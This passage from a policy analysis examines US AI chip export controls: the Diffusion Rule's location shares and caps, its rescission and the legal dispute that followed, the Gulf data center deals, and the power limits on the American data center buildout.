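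An operator at the 50 percent limit had to add a chip in the United States for each one it added abroad. At the 7 percent limit, each additional chip in Malaysia required more than 13 outside Malaysia. Chip denial could have supported the onshore buildout in this way, because every export needed permission and the government asked for compute at home in return.

A company could also reach the 50 percent share by building less abroad. Suppose an operator plans 400,000 chips in the United States and 600,000 abroad. It could move 100,000 of them home, add 200,000 at home, or cancel 200,000 abroad. Each option would bring the American share to 50 percent, but canceling would add nothing to American compute. Because electricity was scarce in the United States in 2025, canceling would often have been the easiest option.

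The half-at-home requirement also had a large gap. It did not apply to companies that built only in the United States and the eighteen allied countries, because they needed no permit. An American operator could have put 60 percent of its chips in Norway and Japan without breaking the rule, as long as it did not also want the universal permit for sites in the middle group.

Regardless of how much anyone built at home, the limit would have prevented any middle-group government from holding more than 7 percent of a universal operator's compute. This would have limited that government's leverage.

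### The control on model weights

BIS also required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), this was the first time the United States had put such weights under export control. BIS would presume denial of license applications for destinations outside the top group. Companies based in the United States or the top group could still store weights at secure facilities in middle-group countries. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained on American chips.

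BIS reasoned that weights are harder to contain than hardware. Someone who steals them once can copy them indefinitely and remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. But customers anywhere could keep using the models over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on such access. BIS took a stricter approach in June 2026. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) describes a private BIS letter that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, after which the model went offline.

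BIS exempted models with published weights, judging that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one, since nobody would need to steal such a model when a better one was free to download. Whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger model, more American closed models would therefore become exempt without any decision in Washington. A week after BIS issued the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time.

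CSIS saw a perverse incentive here. A developer in Jakarta or Riyadh who trained a large model on American chips could escape the control by publishing the weights, which would strengthen the open-source movement that Chinese companies were leading. The incentive was real, but it applied only to developers who could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and would otherwise have kept it closed, and the middle group had very few of those in 2025.

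### The reasoning behind the rule, and the order on federal land

BIS said that exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, increases the risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a trustworthy company in an allied country. It also said that the world cannot get the full benefit of AI unless foreign companies have plenty of chips, and that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad to stay ahead and to serve foreign customers well.

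BIS differed from Aschenbrenner on the third point. It assumed that American companies would need foreign sites, and tried to limit the share of their computing power located abroad. It also wanted the largest clusters and newest model weights to spread in stages, so that the government could study the risks of each generation of models before they spread worldwide. BIS explained how it had sized the quotas for national operators, but gave no derivation for the figures of 50, 25 and 7 percent.

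Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which RAND published the day after the rule came out, describes the rule as an attempt to keep the United States and its partners ahead, manage security risks, and let useful technology spread, three goals that seem to conflict. Heim explains that compute gives leverage to whoever supplies the chips, because the supplier can set conditions on how the rest of the world builds AI. The framework uses this leverage to put cloud companies from the top group in the lead, which explains why BIS cared so much about who owned a data center as well as where it stood. The plan depends on buyers having no other supplier, since the leverage would otherwise disappear.

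The same week, on January 14, Biden addressed the domestic half of the strategy by signing Executive Order 14141, on leadership in AI infrastructure. He instructed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites on federal land that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to cover their needs. The aim was to start building by January 2026 and reach full operation by the end of 2027. President Trump replaced the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land.

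The rule and the order were legally independent but complemented each other. The rule made foreign sites harder to use, and the order was supposed to make American ones easier to build. An operator at its 50 percent limit would have needed American land and power before it could expand abroad. But the federal sites were not due to reach full operation until the end of 2027, when the last of the rule's published quotas ran out. Until then, operators would have had to find most of their American power elsewhere.

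### Whom the shares would have bound

The 50 percent and 25 percent limits would probably have changed nothing at first for most American companies. Using SemiAnalysis data, CSIS reports that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that the United States and the eighteen allies together had over three quarters. These shares are almost exactly the rule's thresholds. American operators must have had even more room than the shares suggest, because the world total includes Chinese companies, which have little capacity in the United States. An individual company could still have been closer to a limit than the average, because the data measure electrical capacity and BIS would have counted chips.

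In early January 2025, before BIS published the rule, Microsoft announced that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its current fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States. It was already planning to do what the rule would have required.

The Carnegie Endowment similarly argues that parts of the framework look more dramatic than they are, because most AI compute was already in the United States and American companies dominated cloud computing. It still expected the rule to discourage large clusters in the middle group of countries and encourage more data centers at home. Both can be true, because limits that fit the existing distribution of compute can still stop it from changing. That distribution was changing fast in early 2025; Malaysia, for example, had 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027.

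The rule would have had the most effect in places like Malaysia. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the figure Aschenbrenner used, the chips allowed under Malaysia's national cap would have used about 50 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned capacity. Companies with permits would have had to fill the rest. CSIS expected that owners with half-empty buildings and loans to repay would lease to American cloud companies, which could move in at once, rather than wait for a national permit. That would have given American companies more control over foreign data centers, as Heim predicted.

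The 7 percent limit would have made it hard for universal operators to own all the advanced chips planned for Malaysia. CSIS says nearly half of the country's planned capacity was designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. At one kilowatt each, that is about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. To own them all, universal operators would have needed 25 million worldwide. National permits could have covered part of the gap. But ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any chips ByteDance wanted to own there.

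Among American companies, Oracle had the most to lose. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put more than the permitted 7 percent of its compute there. The arithmetic supports this. CSIS puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. If Oracle spent half of its investment on chips, it could buy 130,000 of them and would need about 1.9 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the limit. If it spent only a quarter, it would still need more than 900,000.

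Oracle could apparently also have applied for a national permit for Malaysia, which had no 7 percent limit. The permit's quota of 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 was twice what Oracle would have needed. BIS said companies from almost anywhere could apply, with certain limitations. But Malaysia's government would first have had to reach an arrangement with Washington, and four federal departments would have reviewed the application. A company with customers waiting could reasonably see these requirements as a serious obstacle.

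Compute that the rule kept out of Malaysia would not necessarily have gone to the United States. CSIS expected Australia to gain most because it had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, plenty of energy, and experienced data center companies near the same Asian customers. An operator with more than half its chips in the United States could move a Malaysian project to Sydney and still meet all the required shares. The rule was therefore better suited to keeping large clusters within an alliance than to bringing them to the United States.

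### Objections from companies and analysts

Nvidia objected the day the rule came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. BIS had largely addressed the point about gaming by extending an existing license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers to nearly every country outside the arms-embargoed group. Nvidia's concern about sales was better founded, since the caps would have blocked sales to real customers, although in a shortage like that of 2026 it could have sold most of those chips elsewhere.

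Oracle complained more loudly. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck published a series of posts from December 2024 to February 2025, warning among other things that the rule would hand foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers did not have enough chips to take over these markets in 2025. CSIS cites a forecast that China would have produced 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of that year, compared with 14.3 million generally more powerful accelerators that American companies would deploy in the United States alone. China was also likely to keep most of the chips it made.

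Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, first said that the company was confident it could comply. At the end of February, he asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical limits on middle-group countries but keep the security standards. He worried that customers there would look for another supplier if they could not be sure of getting enough American computing power. This objection holds even if demand never reaches the limits, because a government that moves its hospitals and tax records onto an American cloud needs to know how much computing power will be available in ten years, and BIS had published no quotas beyond 2027.

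CSIS extends the argument from customers to whole countries and calls the risk strategic drift. It thinks several countries in the middle group might gradually build modest AI industries of their own, good enough for most purposes and less dependent on Washington. It does not expect them to defect to China, which had too few chips to offer. CSIS also rejects the defense that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI anyway, since even a country that is unlikely to succeed can object to being barred from trying. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that allies in the middle group strongly criticized the rule. On this view, the least restrictive limits were the worst trade-off, because they caused resentment without changing where any chips went.

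Drift is hard to test because the rule ended before it applied, and any country that drifted later also had other reasons. CSIS also describes buyers that the rule would have helped. Those in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for every advanced chip. The rule gave them a small-order exception and a predictable national allowance, and CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clarity. Countries that had been free to buy before, such as Malaysia and India, had the most reason to resent the rule.

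CNAS supported the rule's security aims but doubted whether the government could run it. In April, CNAS (2025) urged officials to match any revision to their capacity to enforce it, and warned that even a short pause in controls could set off stockpiling and smuggling. The concern about capacity seems right, because BIS would have had to track purchases against a separate cap for every middle-group country, review each operator's reports on every site, and keep up with thousands of small buyers, using new forms and with four months to prepare.

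In the Rhodium Group analysis *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) list five assumptions that had to be true for the whole approach to succeed: that controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking, that they would confine Chinese AI to its home market, that the United States could turn its dominance into lasting dependence abroad, that American companies could protect their expensive models from free riders, and that demand for energy would grow in line with demand for AI.

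Goujon and colleagues also complain that the rule's ratios and caps "defy market logic in some cases." This is accurate but a weak objection, since BIS wanted to override the market's preference for places with cheap power and generous subsidies. Their criticism of the rule's assumptions is stronger. DeepSeek offered R1 at about 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's comparable model and released the weights for free. They do not conclude that large clusters had become unnecessary, because American developers could use the same efficiencies to build bigger models. But an export rule that covered American chips and closed American models could do little to keep a free Chinese model out of Malaysia or Brazil.

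The assumption about Chinese chipmaking matters most to the rule, because the leverage Heim describes disappears once a second supplier can fill large orders. Goujon and colleagues cite press reports that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, had raised the usable share of the Ascend chips it made from 20 to 40 percent in about a year, which would double the number of usable chips if production stayed the same. They attribute part of the risk to a gap among allies. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted spare parts and upgrades for Chinese factories, but still allowed their companies' engineers to service the machines already there.

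## The May 2025 rescission and the Gulf data center deals

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to start, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." BIS said it would issue a replacement, and promised in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the new rule would be "much simpler."

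The complaint about second-tier countries echoes CSIS's earlier point about resentment among countries in the middle group. But BIS did not mention the location shares, including the requirement that American operators with a universal permit keep half of their AI compute in the United States. The rescission removed the only official formula that tied chip exports to the onshore buildout, and BIS did not say whether it would have worked.

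Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the older chip controls on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained in place. The announcement's effects therefore varied widely by country. Most buyers in Malaysia or India no longer faced a cap or needed a license. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had needed licenses before the rule and still needed them, but they lost the quotas they would have used to predict how many chips they could get. They had to bargain with Washington instead.

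### The guidance issued the same day

BIS also published three guidance documents on China. They notify companies of what BIS knows or suspects, so that a company cannot easily claim ignorance later, but they are not regulations.

In one document, BIS said it presumes that China's advanced AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, were made in violation of export controls, because their makers probably used American technology or tools without permission. American rules forbid anyone to deal in goods they know were made or shipped in violation of those controls, so a company that uses these chips without authorization, even outside the United States, risks penalties, though it may obtain them for technical evaluation. The warning has little effect inside China. It matters more to a bank or telephone company in a third country that also does business with Americans, and it makes Nvidia's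 chips the safer purchase there.

Under another document, a cloud provider or chip exporter that knows its chips will train an AI model for a Chinese company must treat this as a warning sign and ask whether the model could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If it could, the provider or exporter needs a license. The remaining document lists signs of diversion, such as a customer who never bought advanced chips before October 2022 or whose final delivery address is unknown, and recommends checks such as site visits.

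The training guidance leaves a large gap. A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that once BIS formally removed the diffusion rule, no American export control would restrict renting computing power over the internet. The guidance probably would not have covered a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia to train a shopping assistant.

### Eighteen months of an unenforced rule

The announcement did not change the law. BIS had published two versions of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares their wording in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the PDF, which was dated a day earlier. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal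 Regulations until the process was complete. The *National Law Review* commentary likens this to throwing away something that works before buying its replacement.

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The official agenda described the rule's purpose as rescinding "portions" of the diffusion rule. BIS withdrew the final rule on March 13 without a public explanation, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

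Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule, which BIS would have had to submit to Congress. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, that it had nothing to review in the planned rescission because BIS had not yet taken the necessary steps. But it held that the refusal to enforce was a rule, since it was final, covered every exporter and changed what they had to do. The Commerce Department objected that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO distinguished the case from the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for student borrowers who missed payments, because those borrowers still owed the money, while exporters no longer had to meet the diffusion rule's new requirements. Commerce had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace," which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal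 matter.

GAO cannot make an agency act on such a decision. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the announcement to Congress or indicated whether it would. The Senate printed the decision in its record of May 18, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces. To overturn the policy, Congress would have needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

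The diffusion rule's uncertain status caused a more practical problem with Chinese-owned companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company, anywhere, with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In January 2025, BIS moved this requirement, for the more powerful of two classes of chip, into the diffusion rule's new worldwide licensing section. In May, it said it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied to those chips. There was no such doubt about the less powerful class, because BIS had never moved that part of the text.

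BIS settled the question on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the rescission. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 license requirement, a central part of chip denial, still applied everywhere outside the United States. BIS also told legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice." The law firm Crowell & Moring advised exporters to trace each customer's ultimate owner, whatever country the customer operates in.

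BIS removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in an interim final rule that also brought back licensing for a number of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two parts that BIS kept: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS dropped the control on model weights. By then the diffusion rule had existed for 22 months, and BIS had declined to enforce it for 18 of them.

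### The agreements with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The rescission coincided with President Trump's tour of the Gulf. On May 15, 2025, he and the Emirati president unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company with close ties to the Emirati government, leads the project with American partners. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and others.

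The two governments also discussed how many advanced Nvidia chips the UAE could buy, which CNAS puts at 500,000 a year. Press reports at the time said that about a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. CNAS describes the Saudi agreement, by contrast, as a set of deals between companies, worth more than $80 billion in AI investment across the two countries. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched that same month.

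Export licenses lagged behind the deal announcements. Microsoft said it had received licenses in September 2025 to ship Nvidia GB300s equivalent in computing power to 60,400 older A100s to the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent.

The law firm Steptoe wrote that the diffusion rule would have barred both companies from such orders. That is true of the volumes discussed in May, but may not be true of those Washington licensed in November. The comparison below follows CSIS in converting the national cap of 50,000 H100s to about 13,000 GB300s, and assumes that all the chips discussed were GB300s.

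| Limit or volume | GB300s |
|---|---|
| Diffusion rule: one country, 2025 through 2027 | 13,000 |
| Diffusion rule: one operator with a national permit, end of 2025 | 26,000 |
| Diffusion rule: the same operator, end of 2026 | 70,000 |
| Diffusion rule: the same operator, 2027 | 83,000 |
| Licensed to G42 in November 2025 | 35,000 |
| Discussed for G42, each year | 100,000 |
| Discussed for the whole UAE, each year | 500,000 |

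With a national permit, G42 could have bought its 35,000 chips under the old rule by the end of 2026. But a single year's purchases at the rate discussed in May would have taken it past the rule's last published quota. American operators putting 400,000 chips a year into one middle-group country would have had to add about 5.7 million equally powerful chips a year worldwide to stay under the 7 percent limit.

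The White House said that the UAE would align its national security regulations with American ones and protect American technology from diversion. Two months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, CNAS wrote that the parties were still working out the details of the deal. The Commerce Department made its November licenses conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. The Biden administration took a similar approach to G42 in 2024. According to Steptoe, it demanded new security measures and fewer partnerships with Chinese technology firms in return for chips.

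The investment condition is the part of the deal most directly relevant to the pairing of domestic construction with chip controls. According to the White House, the UAE promised to build, finance or invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This one-for-one match is similar to the diffusion rule's requirement that operators keep at least half of their computing power at home. But the promise comes from a foreign government rather than from the operators, and neither side has published a deadline or a method for measuring compliance.

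### What was running by late 2026

Construction in Abu Dhabi was far short of the planned capacity. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 percent of the planned total, should start operating before the end of the year. Aleria, a smaller Abu Dhabi company, had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips by August, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

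Humain's plans are even larger relative to its existing capacity. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) puts the company's target at more than 6 gigawatts. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain had AMD systems serving customers in the kingdom by August. In October, Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says 50 of those megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not name. The same month, the Dutch cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

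EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the Nvidia expansion at about 27,000 GPUs for up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, and 500,000 would need about 1.6 gigawatts. If the UAE imported 500,000 chips a year, it would fill its 5-gigawatt campus in a little over three years.

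Power connections are being arranged before the chips arrive. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes two loans that Humain signed in November 2026, one for chips that draw about 25 megawatts and one for grid connections that could carry 1 gigawatt. The full UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

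War has changed the plans for Gulf data centers more than chip policy has. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Six months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that services from the two sites were still disrupted. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base where American aircraft are stationed. In September, Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that planners were replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites around the country and considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule. Work on the campus continued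 in the meantime.

### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump made selling American AI abroad a general policy. Executive Order 14320 told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and servers, cloud services and networking, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

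A country that buys only Nvidia chips can run Chinese models on them, and several of the best free models are Chinese. The government hopes that selling the whole system will make American software the default as well. Companies in the program must still obey export controls, so the restrictions on chips for China apply to every package. They must also state how much of the hardware is made in American factories. The order does not require companies to say where they keep their own compute, and it does not limit how much any country may buy.

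The program also does not keep partners below the frontier, a limit CNAS recommended six days later. The Abu Dhabi campus would be hard to reconcile with that limit. By Aschenbrenner's projections, a country with 5 gigawatts at one site between 2026 and 2028 would be at or close to the frontier.

### Do clusters in the Gulf add to the American lead?

The answer depends partly on whether one counts chips by owner or by location. If Microsoft runs 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, an American company controls them and can use them to train models or serve customers, so they belong on the American side of the compute ratio. But a foreign government controls the land and the power supply. Supporters of the deals tend to count by owner and critics by location.

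Supporters of the Gulf deals had a good argument in 2025, when American companies were short of electricity. If a chip would otherwise have sat unused in Virginia for lack of a grid connection, running it in Abu Dhabi increased the total computing power in use.

The argument had weakened by the time the chips were due to arrive. In 2026 the shortage was of chips, and the Institute for Progress's three conditions for one sale to displace another all seem to hold for the newest chips: G42 and American companies want the same ones, the factories cannot make enough, and Nvidia has American customers for any that the Gulf does not take. The loss to American companies would be smaller than the total exports, because they would operate most of the chips planned for the UAE. A fairer measure of what they might give up is the 100,000 chips a year discussed for G42, which is less than 1 percent of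 the chips that American companies would have at home by the end of 2025, according to a forecast that CSIS cites.

Supporters also argue that if America does not sell to the Gulf, Huawei will. CNAS expects American sales to crowd out Chinese influence and give Washington leverage over how other countries use AI. Huawei was short of chips in 2025, so this argument can only apply to later years. A country that has built its data centers and trained its engineers around Nvidia's products will find it expensive to switch once Huawei can supply large volumes. This is plausible but untested. Humain's partners include Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). All of them are American, as supporters would expect, but the list might look the same if Huawei had never been a serious contender. And Washington had already gotten G42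 to pull back from Chinese partners in 2024, when it was offering far fewer chips.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed the deals, answered critics worried about diversion by arguing that the racks holding modern AI chips weigh about two tons each, so an inspector can visit a data center and count them. That is convincing for a large campus but less so for many small buyers. Steptoe worried that separate deals with separate terms could leave gaps through which chips reach blacklisted firms. Counting racks also does nothing about remote access, which BIS did not restrict directly until November 2026.

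Nothing public suggests that the UAE or Saudi Arabia has stolen a model or seized a site, as Aschenbrenner feared a Gulf host might. The damage so far came from a third country, and it is the critics' best evidence. Security audits and promises about diversion don't protect against missiles. Dispersing the campus would make it harder to destroy but would also create more sites to guard and inspect. Even so, the Gulf clusters were a small part of American compute in 2026, so losing them would have been very expensive for the companies involved but would barely have reduced the national lead. That would change if the UAE and Humain built the combined 11 gigawatts they have planned.

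The UAE has promised to match its data centers with American ones, which could settle much of the dispute if every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi brought another to the United States. Aleria's expansion does include a new American data center. But the UAE can also meet the promise by investing in a project instead of building one. If Emirati money goes into a Texas site that an American company would have built anyway, the investment adds no American compute.

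## The American data center buildout and its power limits

The Gulf deals made most sense while American companies had chips they could not power at home. Whether chips or power are scarcer also determines how well export controls support the domestic buildout. If American sites are short of chips, a chip that Nvidia may not sell to China can be installed in Texas or Indiana, but if they are short of power, it may sit in a warehouse or go to an ally with a spare grid connection.

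### Spending, sites and the American share

The $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues forecast for 2026 turned out too low. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the guidance that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October at $720 to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and he thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this spending is not for AI. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the quarter, of which about $51 billion went to its cloud business.

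Most of the money buys computing equipment. Google put about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending in the quarter into servers and networking, and the rest into data centers. The chips cannot run without a grid connection, but the connection costs little compared with them, so total spending is a poor guide to power problems.

The largest sites have now passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW running. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. These figures cover the computing hardware but not the cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute, infers many of them from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five to fall within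 a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The largest sites under construction are about twice as big:

| Site | Planned computing power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

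Aschenbrenner's projection of a 1 GW cluster in 2026 was about right. The 10 GW cluster he projected for 2028 would be roughly the size of all five of these sites together.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing per watt at the record sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, so better chips ease the power limit somewhat even without new power plants. Planned sites suggest slower growth in power, from 1,037 MW in November 2026 to 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, or a doubling about every 16 months. But Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and companies can finish a large site in less than two years, so the biggest site of 2028 may not be on the list yet.

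Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, with 14 percent in China and less than 5 percent in the European Union. Like all such counts, this one was incomplete. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of world AI compute in September 2026. Still, the American lead is so large that it could remain even after a big error in the count was corrected.

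### Federal permits and federal land

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, on federal permits for data centers, the same day he set up the AI exports program. The order directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large AI data centers and the power lines and power plants that serve them, and to make federal land available. The Department of Energy then chose four of its own sites to offer developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

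*Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), from RAND, a research organization that often works for the government, rated 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centers and three retired power plants on how much power they could supply. Most had moderate potential. The best were the private Stargate site, the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. None of the four sites the department had already chosen was among the best. Federally owned sites still need electricity, though the department may have had good reasons other than power for its choice.

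Federal permits are also a fairly small part of the delay. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) started from 66 barriers and kept 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. Faster permits and better use of federal land could free 16 to 54 GW of capacity. Reforms to how power plants connect to the grid could free 65 to 130 GW, and wider use of backup and on-site generators could free 11 to 106 GW. Running existing lines harder could add up to 7 GW, for a total of 92 to 297 GW. RAND gets this range by adding up the parts, so the upper end assumes every reform goes as well as possible. RAND also warns that faster permits achieve little if new plants then face a long wait to connect to the grid.

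States and counties control much of what a developer needs. Stargate Abilene got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, but say the estimate applies mainly to places like Texas and much less to California.

### What limits the places to run chips

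The most common obstacle is the grid connection. Developers must wait for permission to connect both data centers and the power plants that would supply them. A new American power source took five years on average to connect in 2023, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) reports queues of more than five years in some regions. Projects in Texas take two to three years, against five to seven in most of the country, because the Texas grid operator lets plants connect before all the transmission upgrades are ready and cuts their output when the lines are full. That helps explain why, according to *AI for AI* (2026), developers have planned about 100 GW of data centers in Texas, more than in the next two states combined.

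The United States as a whole may not be short of electricity. S&P Global finds about 70 GW of spare generating capacity in the tightest hours of the year, against about 85 GW of data center requests by 2030, though it thinks operators face far tighter limits than that 15 GW shortfall suggests. Many of the requests are speculative. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay. If the same share of the 85 GW were dropped, about 28 GW would remain, well within the spare capacity. The International Energy Agency also calculates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* places the immediate problem in particular regions, where data centers are being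 built faster than power lines and plants.

Companies that cannot wait build their own power plants. About 30 percent of planned American data centers are expected to use on-site power, which can save a year or more. The first Colossus site in Tennessee uses roughly 460 MW of gas turbines. But Harris and Harris found that turbines were sold out in 2025, and they remain scarce. GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the model, while analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that the wait is two to three years or more for large turbines and shorter for small ones. A company can combine many small turbines, but this gets harder as sites approach a gigawatt.

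Developers can avoid both queues by using solar panels and batteries. Newkirk and colleagues modeled a data center in each part of the continental United States and compared four ways to power it: a grid connection, its own gas plant, and two kinds of solar plant with batteries. One of the solar designs avoids conversion losses by keeping the power as direct current all the way to the chips. That design rarely produced the cheapest electricity, but it became the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations once they counted the value of the computing a company loses while it waits, or 55 percent if gas turbines arrived sooner. Earlier research they cite estimates that permitting and building such a plant takes about two years. If that is right, power shortages can delay an American cluster by little more than two years, provided the developer has enough land and money. Nobody has yet tried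 this for a whole site on the scale of New Carlisle.

Almost any large site also needs transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission line and the building. North American buyers now wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds weak points in the supply of electrical equipment for off-grid projects too. Most large transformers come from abroad, and China makes many of their critical parts. It also controls some of the minerals needed for chips and magnets. China therefore has some ability to delay American data centers while the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips.

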